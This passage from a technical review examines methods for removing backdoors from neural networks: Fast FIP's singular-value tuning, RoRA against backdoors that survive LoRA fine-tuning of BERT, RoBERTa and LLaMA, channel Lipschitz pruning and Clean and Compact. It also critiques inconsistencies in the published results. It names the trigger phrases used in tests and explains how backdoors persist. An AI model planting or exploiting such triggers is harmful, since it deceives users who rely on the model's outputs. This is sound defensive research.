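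$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L_p ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal L_p$ is the cross-entropy plus the penalty. Ordinary gradient descent looks for the largest improvement per unit of change in the weights, and the natural gradient looks for the largest improvement per unit of change in the predictions. It therefore takes longer steps in directions where the weights barely affect the predictions. Inverting $F$ is impractical for a whole network but feasible for a last layer with 5,120 weights, as in their CIFAR-10 model.

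The natural gradient reduced the ASR much more than ordinary gradient descent did. After 100 passes over 500 clean images, ordinary gradient descent on the last layer had reduced the ASR for BadNets only from 100% to 98.27%, and $\lambda_{\max}$ was still 556.1. With the natural gradient, the ASR was 1.86% and $\lambda_{\max}$ was 2.79. For Blend, Trojan and the input-aware attack, the ASRs were 94–97% with ordinary gradient descent and 0.4–2.6% with the natural gradient.

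Ordinary gradient descent is more likely to be limited here by slow progress than by local minima. Karim and colleagues suggest that it gets stuck in bad local minima, which are more common in small networks, but when the features are fixed and only a linear last layer is trained, the cross-entropy is convex, so any local minimum is global. With 2,500 passes, ordinary gradient descent reduced the ASR to 7% for Blend and to 0.3% for SIG, an attack that overlays a wave pattern, though it was still 82% for BadNets.

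### Cause or correlation

Sharpness and ASR fall together in these experiments, but one may not cause the other. In the 2023 experiments, plain fine-tuning of the whole network also reduced $\lambda_{\max}$ for BadNets from 573.8 to 4.42 and the ASR to 4.87%. Plain fine-tuning doesn't penalise sharpness, so the drop in sharpness may be a by-product of further training on clean images.

A network can be free of a backdoor without being as flat as the repaired ones. The clean network's $\lambda_{\max}$ was about 20, roughly seven times theirs. A fairly smooth network may also contain a backdoor. When the attacker added a smoothness penalty to the training, the ASR was still 76%, but Karim and colleagues do not give $\lambda_{\max}$ for that network, so how smooth it became is unknown.

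Another problem is that $\lambda_{\max}$ can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a tiny network multiplies a positive input by $a$ and then by $b$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ for an input of 1. At any minimum, $ab=1$ and $\lambda_{\max}=a^2+b^2$. The weights $a=b=1$ give $\lambda_{\max}=2$, while $a=10$, $b=0.1$ give $\lambda_{\max}\approx100$, but both networks produce the same output for every input. Multiplying all of a layer's singular values by a constant rescales the layer in the same way, so Fast FIP could in principle lower $\lambda_{\max}$ partly by rescaling layers, with no effect on the backdoor.

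It is also unclear which images Karim and colleagues used to measure sharpness. In 2023, they wrote that they measured the Hessian on clean training data, but in the appendix to their 2024 paper, they describe the data as clean and triggered images, all with their true labels. Both papers report the same values before repair. If the data included triggered images, the network had been trained to misclassify some of the images used in the measurement. Correcting those predictions would change $\lambda_{\max}$ directly, so its fall would partly result from the repair's success instead of explaining it.

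The best evidence that sharpness has a causal effect comes from experiments that encourage flatness while keeping the rest of the repair similar. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. In 2023, Karim and colleagues fine-tuned all layers with and without SAM against seven attacks. SAM lowered the ASR for every attack, and the average fell from 7.0% to 5.9%. Removing the Fisher trace from Fast FIP also makes the repair worse, as the ablation below shows. Penalising sharpness therefore seems to help somewhat, but it may work by shrinking singular values that the trigger uses, so neither result establishes that sharpness keeps a backdoor in place.

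### The ablation

Karim and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10. They used the four attacks introduced earlier and four others. Trojan designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons, LIRA learns a barely visible trigger, and CLB and SIG leave the labels of the poisoned images unchanged. Each cell gives ASR / ACC in per cent, and the last row averages the eight attacks.

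| Attack | Before repair | All weights | Singular values only (Fast FIP) | Fast FIP without the Fisher trace | Fast FIP without the clean-data penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 92.96 | 1.72 / 89.19 | 1.86 / 89.32 | 5.54 / 90.62 | 1.50 / 87.28 |
| Blend | 100 / 94.11 | 1.05 / 91.58 | 0.38 / 92.17 | 4.74 / 91.88 | 0.52 / 89.36 |
| Trojan | 100 / 89.57 | 3.18 / 86.74 | 2.64 / 87.21 | 5.91 / 87.68 | 2.32 / 84.43 |
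| Input-aware | 100 / 92.52 | 1.47 / 90.42 | 1.17 / 90.97 | 3.93 / 91.26 | 1.25 / 88.14 |
| CLB | 100 / 92.78 | 1.31 / 90.93 | 1.04 / 91.37 | 2.66 / 91.56 | 0.92 / 88.20 |
| SIG | 100 / 88.64 | 0.24 / 85.37 | 0.12 / 86.16 | 2.75 / 86.79 | 0.17 / 83.80 |
| WaNet | 98.64 / 92.29 | 2.56 / 89.30 | 2.38 / 89.67 | 6.38 / 90.43 | 2.06 / 86.75 |
| LIRA | 99.25 / 92.15 | 2.88 / 89.52 | 2.53 / 89.82 | 5.24 / 89.55 | 2.70 / 87.17 |
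| Average | 99.7 / 91.9 | 1.8 / 89.1 | 1.5 / 89.6 | 4.6 / 90.0 | 1.4 / 86.9 |

Tuning only the singular values instead of all the weights made little difference to either score. On average, ACC was 0.5 points higher and ASR was 0.3 points lower. ACC improved for all eight attacks, but Karim and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between repeated runs, so such a small gain may be due to chance. The clearer benefit is speed, since the repair took about 21 seconds instead of 92.

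The clean-data penalty had a larger effect on ACC. Fast FIP lost 5.0 points of ACC relative to the backdoored network without the penalty, and 2.3 points with it. Freezing the singular vectors is therefore not enough to protect performance on clean images, even though it leaves very few values to tune. Removing the penalty lowered the ASR for four attacks and raised it for the other four, so the penalty had no consistent effect on the backdoor.

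Removing the Fisher trace term raised ASR for every attack, from an average of 1.5% to 4.6%, and improved ACC by 0.4 points. Training on clean images still removed most of the backdoor, so in these networks the trigger probably shares enough directions with clean images for the remaining terms to weaken it.

Karim and colleagues did not test tuning the singular values with no penalties, or tuning all the weights with only one of the two penalties. They report plain fine-tuning of all the weights for seven of the eight attacks, excluding WaNet, with averages of 6.0% ASR and 87.4% ACC. For the same seven attacks, adding both penalties gave 1.7% ASR and 89.1% ACC, and also restricting training to the singular values gave 1.4% and 89.6%. On these figures, most of the improvement comes from the penalties. The comparison is imperfect because plain fine-tuning ran for 125 passes over the data, while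 the ablation experiments probably ran for 50, the standard setting for FIP on CIFAR-10.

Some of these figures are also unexpectedly close to those in the earlier paper. For all seven attacks that appear in both papers, the ASR of Fast FIP in the ablation equals, to two decimal places, the ASR that Karim and colleagues reported in 2023 for natural gradient fine-tuning of the last layer. For BadNets, Blend, Trojan and the input-aware attack, $\lambda_{\max}$ and the trace of the Hessian after repair are identical too. The clean accuracies for these four are either equal or differ by exactly one or three points. Two algorithms that change different parts of a network would be very unlikely to agree this closely.

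The results for the comparison methods have a similar problem. The ANP figures in the 2024 sharpness results differ from the 2023 figures for plain fine-tuning only by whole numbers. For BadNets, for example, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 8.42 for ANP and 4.42 for fine-tuning, and the ASR is 6.87% for ANP and 4.87% for fine-tuning. Within the 2024 paper, plain fine-tuning and ANP have the same ASR for three attacks, and Fast FIP's ASR for SIG is 0.12% in the ablation but 0.92% in the main results. Neither paper explains any of this. The cause could be mistakes in assembling the tables, but readers cannot tell from the published figures which method produced which numbers.

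The fall in $\lambda_{\max}$ from 573.8 to 2.79 and Fast FIP's half-point advantage over tuning all the weights are therefore weak evidence about Fast FIP in particular. The evidence for the two penalties is somewhat better, because the two columns with a penalty removed do not repeat results from 2023. The averages are 1.4% ASR and 86.9% ACC without the clean-data penalty, and 4.6% ASR and 90.0% ACC without the Fisher trace. This suggests that the trace does more to remove the backdoor and the clean-data penalty does more to preserve accuracy, though the result still needs independent replication.

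## Counting the parameters, the time and the memory

Fast FIP tunes far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning. Karim and colleagues give the example of a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and a 5 × 5 window. Its kernel has 256 × 128 × 5 × 5 = 819,200 weights. Reshaped into a 256 × 3,200 matrix, the kernel has at most 256 singular values. Fast FIP tunes these instead of the weights, which makes 3,200 times fewer numbers. The ratio always equals the length of the matrix's longer side.

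They give no total for a whole network, but it follows by arithmetic from the layer sizes. These are the counts for ResNet-18 in the form people use for CIFAR-10:

| Part of the network | Weights | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, a 64 × 27 matrix | 1,728 | 27 |
| Four kernels with 64 output channels | 147,456 | 256 |
| Five kernels with 128 output channels | 524,288 | 576 |
| Five kernels with 256 output channels | 2,097,152 | 1,152 |
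| Five kernels with 512 output channels | 8,388,608 | 2,304 |
| Last layer, a 10 × 512 matrix | 5,120 | 10 |
| Total | 11,164,352 | 4,325 |

Normalisation parameters and biases bring the full network to about 11.17 million parameters, roughly 2,600 times the number of singular values.

Language models have larger matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 transformer matrix has 16,777,216 weights and 4,096 singular values. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer and trains only those two. At rank 8, it needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters for this matrix.

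The adapter has 16 times as many parameters as there are singular values, but it can make edits that changing the singular values cannot. For example, projecting out a direction $d$ turns $W$ into $W-(Wd)d^{\top}$. The subtracted term has rank one, so a rank-1 adapter with 8,192 parameters can reproduce the projection exactly. Singular-value tuning can do so only if $d$ is a singular vector of $W$.

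### Why the time falls less than the count

Tuning fewer numbers saves little of the work of computing gradients. Let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to a layer's weights. Raising $\sigma_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon u_iv_i^{\top}$ to the weights, which changes the loss by $\varepsilon u_i^{\top}Gv_i$. The gradient for the singular value is therefore

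$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\sigma_i}=u_i^{\top}G\,v_i .$$

This is the previous section's formula for a single input, summed over all the images and positions in a batch. The values for all $i$ are the diagonal entries of $U^{\top}GV$. For the 256 × 3,200 kernel, Fast FIP uses 256 of that matrix's 819,200 entries and ignores the others, which would rotate the singular vectors.

Computing these entries still requires the error signal at the layer's output, which backpropagation gets by working back through every later layer. Fast FIP tunes every layer, so each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, and it also has to rebuild the weights from their components. For the largest ResNet-18 kernels, rebuilding takes about 1.2 billion multiplications, while applying the kernel to a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images takes about 4.8 billion.

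LoRA also reduces the number of trained parameters far more than the amount of arithmetic. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) estimates that, for a batch of $N$ inputs, full fine-tuning takes about $3Nd_{\text{out}}d_{\text{in}}$ operations per layer and LoRA takes $2Nd_{\text{out}}d_{\text{in}}+3Ndr$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank and $d$ the layer's width. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 256 times fewer trained parameters but needs only about a third less arithmetic. Measured savings can be somewhat larger. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a test on Llama 2 7B in which LoRA ran 1.9 times faster than full fine-tuning.

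In tests by Karim and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-sized networks, tuning all the weights with their objective took 91.7 seconds and Fast FIP took 20.8 seconds, making it 4.4 times faster. The 20.8 seconds exclude the SVD, which took another 3.63 seconds for ResNet18. Including it raises the total to 24.4 seconds and reduces the speed-up to about 3.8 times.

That is still more than expected from the arithmetic in an ordinary training step, and the Fisher trace may account for part of it. The trace needs squared derivatives for each image, about 11 million when tuning all the weights and 4,325 if Fast FIP takes the trace over singular values. Without the trace, Fast FIP's time fell from 20.8 to 14.4 seconds. Karim and colleagues do not report the time for tuning all the weights without the trace, so we cannot tell how much of the speed-up comes from the trace.

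Differences in code or settings may also matter. In their 2023 paper, Karim and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning of all the weights took 78.1 seconds on the same model of graphics card. That is 0.78 seconds per pass over the data if the run made the 100 passes described elsewhere in the paper. Fast FIP without the trace took 0.29 seconds per pass if it made the standard 50, although both methods have to run the whole network forwards and backwards.

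### Frozen singular vectors still take up memory

Fast FIP does not train the singular vectors, but it has to store them to rebuild the weights. For the 256 × 3,200 kernel, the vectors contain 65,536 + 819,200 = 884,736 numbers, 8% more than the kernel itself. For the whole ResNet-18, they contain about 12.6 million numbers, against 11.2 million weights. The overhead is greater for a square matrix, whose two full sets of singular vectors take twice as much space as the matrix.

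The memory saving comes from the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Many optimisers store one or two extra numbers for every parameter they train, such as a running average of its gradient. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) identifies storing fewer of these numbers as LoRA's main memory saving. In the Llama 2 7B test, LoRA needed about 23 GB and full fine-tuning about 60 GB. Singular-value tuning also stores fewer of these numbers, but it uses part of the memory saved to store the singular vectors.

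According to *Task-Specific Directions* (2024), LoRA-TSD trains eight singular values alongside the LoRA adapter and uses about 21% more memory per GPU than plain LoRA on LLaMA-7B. Changing when the program computes the SVD and how it loads the vectors cut the extra memory to about 7%.

Another way to save memory is to keep only the largest $r$ components. *CERSA* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that does this and trains a small $r\times r$ matrix between the two sets of vectors. With gradients and optimiser states included, its memory relative to an $m\times n$ weight matrix is

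$$c=\frac{mr+nr+4r^2}{mn}.$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $c$ falls below 1 only if $r$ is at most about 1,265, which means dropping more than two thirds of the components. This would change the backdoored model before the repair began and could affect its clean accuracy.

Only the repair needs the extra memory. *OSoRA* (2025), which also freezes the singular vectors, merges everything into one ordinary weight matrix afterwards, and Fast FIP can do the same. The repaired network is then as large and as fast as the original.

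### What other repairs tune

Some repairs train only the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise each channel of a layer's output, then multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 9,600 of these scales and shifts, about twice its number of singular values. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) presents BN-Unlearning, which updates only these parameters. The method is based on the view that triggered images push certain activations above zero after normalisation. Lowering the shift for such a channel can bring the activation back below zero, where the next nonlinear function blocks it. Changing the singular values adds no such shift. However, the defender must find the trigger before using BN-Unlearning.

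Retraining only the last layer means updating 5,120 weights on CIFAR-10. The natural-gradient method from the 2023 paper did this in 38.3 seconds, about half the time of plain fine-tuning. But the last layer grows with the number of classes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it has 2.048 million weights, while the whole network has 14,248 singular values, calculated as before. The natural-gradient method took 1,681 seconds on ImageNet, and plain fine-tuning took 2,772 seconds.

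The number of trained parameters is also a poor predictor of how long training must run. In the same paper, the 2,500 passes of ordinary gradient descent on those 5,120 weights took 907.5 seconds and left several backdoors largely intact.

Closed-form edits compute new weights directly, without training, but the repairer still has to choose how many directions to remove, how far to shrink a singular value, or which layers to edit. Fast FIP also has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and the weights of its two penalties, and Karim and colleagues used different training settings for larger datasets. The repairer can train thousands of singular values on clean images but can't use those images to tell which settings remove the backdoor. A method with two sensitive settings may therefore be harder to use than one with 4,000 trained parameters.

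### When a small update fails to forget

Training more parameters doesn't guarantee a repair. Dunnett and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which fine-tuning the feature extractor, the classifier or both was largely ineffective against backdoors. They also review an analysis that found fine-tuning barely changed the size of the weights. This suggests that the size and direction of an update may matter more than how many parameters it changes.

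Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, examine this for language models. An attacker poisons a model before release, and a user then fine-tunes it on clean data for their own task. LoRA usually leaves the backdoor in place. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA disturbs less of what a model has already learned than full fine-tuning does, even when both methods learn the new task equally well. This is an advantage in ordinary use, but here what the model retains includes the backdoor.

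Luong and Chen blame two properties of the adapter's update rather than its low rank, which is a common explanation. The update has low *spectral strength*, meaning that its largest singular value is far smaller than that of the original weights. It also has poor *spectral alignment*, meaning that it does little to support the correct label on clean inputs and still overlaps with directions that the trigger may use.

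They analyse a single linear layer that computes a score for each class from an input of length one. The fine-tuned layer has weights $W+s\,\Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's product and $s$ is a scaling factor. The backdoor loses on a triggered input if the correct label scores higher than the attacker's. This is guaranteed when

$$s>s^{*}=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|\Delta W\|_2},$$

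provided that $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is larger than $\rho_{\text{tr}}$. The three coefficients are fractions of the largest effect that a matrix of that spectral norm could have:

- $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's label on the triggered input.
- $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ measures how strongly the adapter favours the correct label on the clean input.
- $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ limits how much adding the trigger can change the adapter's effect.

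Suppose the original weights have a spectral norm of 20, the adapter has a spectral norm of 1, and the coefficients are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in the order above. Then the threshold is $s^{*}=(0.4/0.2)\times20=40$. If better training reduced $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 20. Luong and Chen tested three language models, and their ordinary LoRA runs used scaling factors of 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA.

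The published proof needs $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ to be an upper limit on the backdoor's effect, but the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. The result holds once this error is corrected, and setting $\rho_{\text{bd}}=1$ is always safe.

To meet the condition, the adapter only has to outweigh the backdoor, which stays in the original weights. Luong and Chen call this task dominance. Cancelling the backdoor directly would take a smaller update, but the user would have to know which direction to cancel.

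### Making the adapter outweigh the backdoor

Luong and Chen's method, RoRA, trains the same two thin matrices as LoRA but changes the training in three ways:

1. During training, it randomly sets a tenth of the original weights to zero at each step. The adapter then has to learn more of the clean task itself, which should raise $\rho_{\text{cl}}$.
2. It penalises overlap between the adapter and the original weights' singular vectors, which should lower $\rho_{\text{tr}}$. With the adapter written as $\Delta W=BA$, the penalty is $\|U^{\top}B\|^2+\|AV\|^2$, multiplied by 10.
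3. After training, it multiplies the adapter by $s=\|W\|_2/\|\Delta W\|_2$ in the top three layers, so that its spectral norm matches that of the original weights.

The penalty may not steer the adapter as Luong and Chen intend. If $W$ is square and has full rank, its singular vectors cover every direction, so $\|U^{\top}B\|=\|B\|$ and $\|AV\|=\|A\|$, and the penalty limits the adapter's size regardless of its direction. The penalty can steer the adapter only if $U$ and $V$ leave out some of the singular vectors, which the published formula doesn't require.

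The rescaling also depends on an untested assumption. Substituting its value of $s$ into the condition gives $\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}>\rho_{\text{bd}}$. Luong and Chen assume that their training brings the left-hand side close to 1, but they do not report measuring it.

The tests of RoRA used a rare-word trigger ("mn") and a sentence trigger ("I watched this 3D movie"). The table gives the ASR in per cent after fine-tuning on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and CR (customer reviews).

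| Model and trigger | SST-2: LoRA | SST-2: all weights | SST-2: RoRA | CR: LoRA | CR: all weights | CR: RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 99.7 | 77.6 | 7.5 | 92.6 | 43.2 | 2.7 |
| BERT, sentence | 100 | 68.2 | 10.5 | 84.2 | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa, word | 99.7 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 99.9 | 46.1 | 7.3 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1 | 9.4 | 17.1 | 98.8 | 20.3 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA, word | 100 | 33.7 | 2.3 | 100 | 99.6 | 4.4 |
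| LLaMA, sentence | 100 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 100 | 90.2 | 10.2 |

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 97% with LoRA, 45% with full fine-tuning and 7% with RoRA. Compared with LoRA, RoRA's clean accuracy averaged about 0.2 points lower, and each training step took 6% to 17% longer. Raising RoRA's rank to 64, which adds parameters, slightly increased the ASR in one test.

RoRA was less reliable on CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical. Full fine-tuning left an ASR of at least 98% for every model and trigger. RoRA reduced the ASR for the word trigger to about 5% in BERT, 6% in RoBERTa and 30% in LLaMA, but the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

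The comparison also favours RoRA because Luong and Chen report its best result from several runs, but copied the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from an earlier paper. RoRA is also sensitive to its settings. With LLaMA on SST-2, the word trigger still had an ASR of 54% when 5% of the original weights were zeroed instead of 10%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from zeroing weights during training. On LLaMA with the sentence trigger, this alone reduced the ASR from 100% to 12.8%, and the full method reduced it to 11.9%. The overlap penalty alone left the ASR at 98.4%. On RoBERTa with the same trigger, however, zeroing weights alone left an ASR of 65.7%, and the full method reduced it to 17.1%.

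LLaMA's results do not fit part of the explanation Luong and Chen suggested for LoRA's failure, that the adapter learns little because the poisoned model can already do the task. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA classified 51% of SST-2 sentences correctly, about the same as guessing between two classes, yet it still had an ASR of 100% after LoRA. The explanation is plausible for BERT, which scored 76% before fine-tuning.

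The analysis doesn't transfer directly to Fast FIP, whose whole update, $\sum_i\delta_iu_iv_i^{\top}$, lies along the original singular vectors. RoRA's penalty is meant to discourage this overlap, because an adapter that strengthens the clean task could also strengthen the trigger's effect. Fast FIP can use the overlap to weaken the trigger by lowering the singular values that the trigger's effect depends on. Its small number of parameters seriously limits it when the trigger and clean inputs share those singular vectors, as in the two-by-two example, where no choice of singular values could separate them.

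## Shrinking large singular values without any data

Fast FIP retunes singular values by training on clean images, so a defender who has only the weights cannot use it. That defender needs a rule for identifying the suspicious parts of a layer from its weights. The rules in this section, which date from 2022 to 2024, all assume that a backdoor relies on the parts of a layer that amplify their input most, so they delete or shrink parts with unusually large singular values.

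### Channel Lipschitz pruning

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. A trigger is a small change to an image that completely changes the network's answer, so they reasoned that some channels (the outputs of single filters) must be very sensitive to it. A function's Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it.

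For channel $k$ of layer $l$, whose filter has weights $w_k$, the constant satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big)\le\|w_k\|\prod_{i<l}\|W^{(i)}\|_2 .$$

The earlier layers can stretch a change in the input by at most the product of their spectral norms, and a channel's filter can stretch the result by at most its own norm. The ReLU between layers never increases the change. All channels in a layer share the same product, so CLP compares only the filters' norms.

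For a convolutional filter, CLP uses the spectral norm of the filter reshaped into a $c_{\text{in}}\times(hw)$ matrix. This approximation can fall below the true bound. At a single position in the image, a filter can stretch its input by at most the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which for a 64 × 9 matrix can be up to three times the spectral norm.

CLP also merges each filter with the batch normalisation that follows it, multiplying the weights by the learned scale and dividing them by the recorded standard deviation. Without this step, the size of a filter's weights could be a misleading measure of its effect. Dividing a filter's weights and its recorded mean and standard deviation by ten would leave the network's behaviour almost unchanged, but the norm of the unmerged filter would fall to a tenth.

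CLP then sets a filter to zero if its norm exceeds $\mu+u\,s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer. Zheng and colleagues used $u=3$ for CIFAR-10. Suppose 63 of a layer's 64 filters have a norm of 1 and the last has a norm of 3. The threshold is about 1.78, so CLP zeroes the large filter. But if eight of the 64 filters have a norm of 3, the higher mean and standard deviation raise the threshold to about 3.23, and CLP zeroes none of them.

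At $u=3$, CLP can delete at most 10% of the filters in any layer because, by Cantelli's inequality, at most a fraction $1/(1+u^2)$ of a set of numbers can lie $u$ or more standard deviations above the mean. It may therefore miss a backdoor that uses more filters. It may also delete filters from a network that has no backdoor. If the norms were normally distributed, about one filter in 740 would exceed the threshold, or six or seven of the 4,800 in a ResNet-18.

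To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel of a BadNets network changed when they added the trigger to test images. The channels that changed most usually had large norms. But a filter with a large norm tends to respond strongly to any change in its input, so this correlation does not show that such filters are specific to the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues point out that most filters in these measurements reacted somewhat to the trigger and did not form two separate groups, so deleting whole filters may be too crude.

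In Zheng and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CLP reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, while ACC fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. CLP took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they used $u=5$, and the ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9% while ACC fell by one point. The input-aware attack was the hardest to remove on both datasets. Its ASR after the repair was 9.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

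The comparison with other repairs is less reliable. Zheng and colleagues compared CLP with ANP and neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal activations. For three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, their table lists exactly the same ACC and ASR for ANP and NAD, which is probably a copying error.

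### CLP in other researchers' hands

CLP reduced accuracy much more in two other teams' tests. Zheng and colleagues reported that it lowered ACC by 0.4 points on a BadNets network. With the same dataset and architecture, *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi, 2023) reported a drop of 6.8 points, and *Clean & Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reported a drop of 5.7 points. Phan and colleagues also found that CLP lowered average ACC on CIFAR-100 from 70.1% to 51.4%. Both teams were presenting a rival method, so they had little reason to look for CLP's best settings.

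In the more neutral benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, CLP's median results were comparable to those of fine-pruning, even though CLP uses no data. But the ASR stayed high in some settings, and the loss of clean accuracy varied far more than with fine-pruning. The median loss of clean accuracy was also considerably higher on EfficientNet, one of the four architectures they tested.

The choice of $u$ may explain part of this. Zheng and colleagues found that values between 3 and 4 were usually acceptable, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other architectures they tried. A defender without any data cannot measure even ACC, so they would not notice if the usual setting had ruined the network.

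### Adding ten clean images

Hashemifar and colleagues designed their method for a defender who has a handful of clean images, in their tests one for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They start from CLP's spectral norm, with batch normalisation already merged in, and multiply it by a term computed from the images:

$$\text{score}=\text{spectral norm}\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{saliency}}{\text{correlation}\times\text{activation}}} .$$

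Saliency is the average size of the loss gradient for the filter's weights. Correlation measures how closely the filter's activity follows that of other filters in the layer, and activation is the size of its output on clean images. A filter gets a high score if it amplifies strongly and affects the loss, but is rarely active on clean images and behaves unlike the other filters in its layer. The method deletes filters whose scores are far above their layer's average, using the same kind of threshold as CLP.

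Against four attacks, the combined score gave an average ASR of 2.4% and ACC of 89.1%, compared with 6.5% and 87.5% for CLP. The spectral norm contributed most. It was the only one of the four measures that kept the ASR below 12% for every attack when used alone. Correlation alone, for example, reduced the ASR to 0.1% for Blend but left it at 85.5% for Trojan. Ten images are also very few for estimating a correlation.

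This method is also sensitive to its threshold. Hashemifar and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 standard deviations, but at 4 the method deleted nothing from the BadNets and Blend networks, so both backdoors remained. They chose the value by looking at the ASR, which a real defender cannot do.

### How Clean and Compact edits a layer

Clean and Compact (Phan et al., ECCV 2024) shrinks components shared by many filters rather than deleting whole filters. It can compress the network at the same time.

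The method uses a Tucker-2 decomposition, which applies the SVD to the kernel twice. For the 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 kernel of the earlier examples, one SVD uses the 64 × 576 matrix with a row for each output channel, as Fast FIP does. The other uses a 64 × 576 matrix with a row for each input channel. The left singular vectors $U_1$ and $U_2$ give new axes for the output and input channels, and a core array $\mathcal G$ connects them:

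$$\mathcal W=\mathcal G\times_1U_1\times_2U_2 ,$$

where $\times_n$ means multiplication along the $n$-th dimension. A network can run this as three small convolutions in a row. $U_2$ combines the input channels, the core applies the 3 × 3 window, and $U_1$ produces the output channels. Keeping 32 components on each side needs 13,312 weights instead of 36,864.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Decompose every kernel and collect the singular values from both SVDs.
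2. Standardise them within each layer as $z_i=(\sigma_i-\mu)/s$, so that one threshold suits all layers.
3. Shrink the components whose $z_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which Phan and colleagues set to 4.
4. To compress the network, sort the original singular values of all layers together and drop the smallest until the network meets the size limit.
5. Generate 5,120 synthetic images from the repaired network.
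6. Use these images to recover lost accuracy by distillation, updating only the batch-normalisation layers.

The formula that Phan and colleagues print for step 3 contradicts their description of it. The formula multiplies each component by

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\tau s}{z_i},\,1\Big).$$

In a layer whose singular values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a singular value of 8 has $z=6$, and the formula reduces it to about 5.3. But a singular value of 1.5 has $z=-0.5$, so the formula multiplies it by −8, although according to the text it should stay unchanged. If $s$ differs from 1, the formula also moves the threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau s$.

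There are two natural corrections. Replacing $z_i$ with $\sigma_i$ would cap the singular values at $\tau s$, which is 4 in the example. Capping them at $\mu+\tau s$, which is 6 in the example, would match the text, because a singular value of 6 has $z=4$. The conference slides describe scaling along the output channels and then the input channels, which is compatible with either correction. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose one, and the second changes the network less at the same threshold.

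If the text is right, step 3 changes few components. By Cantelli's inequality, at most one component in 17 can exceed a threshold of 4, which is at most seven of the 128 in the example kernel.

### Images recovered from the network

Clean and Compact can generate synthetic images because batch-normalisation layers store each channel's mean and standard deviation from training. It starts from random images and adjusts their pixels over 500 steps until they produce similar statistics in every layer and the network assigns each image to its intended class. It uses the repaired network for this to keep traces of the backdoor out of the images, but some may remain because the stored statistics come from the poisoned training set.

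Earlier repairs also worked around missing data. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) used model inversion, which uses a trained network to reconstruct images resembling its training data. *DHBE* (2023) removes backdoors without data through an adversarial form of distillation. The Clean and Compact version depends on batch normalisation, so it does not carry over directly to most transformers, whose normalisation stores no training statistics.

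In distillation, one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. The original network is the best available teacher because it has the highest clean accuracy, but it also contains the backdoor and could pass it on. Phan and colleagues therefore minimise

$$\|f_{\text{old}}(x)-f_{\text{new}}(x)\|^2-\gamma\,\|f_{\text{old}}(x+\delta)-f_{\text{new}}(x+\delta)\|^2 ,$$

with $\gamma=1$. Here $x$ is a synthetic image and $\delta$ is a small perturbation chosen to cause a misclassification. The repaired network learns to agree with the original on $x$ and to disagree with it on $x+\delta$.

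The second term helps only if the perturbed images affect the network the way triggered images do. In a WaNet test, the network assigned most of them to the attacker's target class, which suggests that the perturbations exploit the same weakness as the trigger. Training takes only five passes over the synthetic images.

### Results without compression

The table gives ASR / ACC in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without compression. NAD and ANP used 1% of the training data, and the other two methods used none. Clean-label is the CLB attack from the Fast FIP ablation.

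| Attack | Before repair | NAD | ANP | CLP | Clean and Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.96 / 94.13 | 13.53 / 90.10 | 0.00 / 88.25 | 3.29 / 88.45 | 4.52 / 92.27 |
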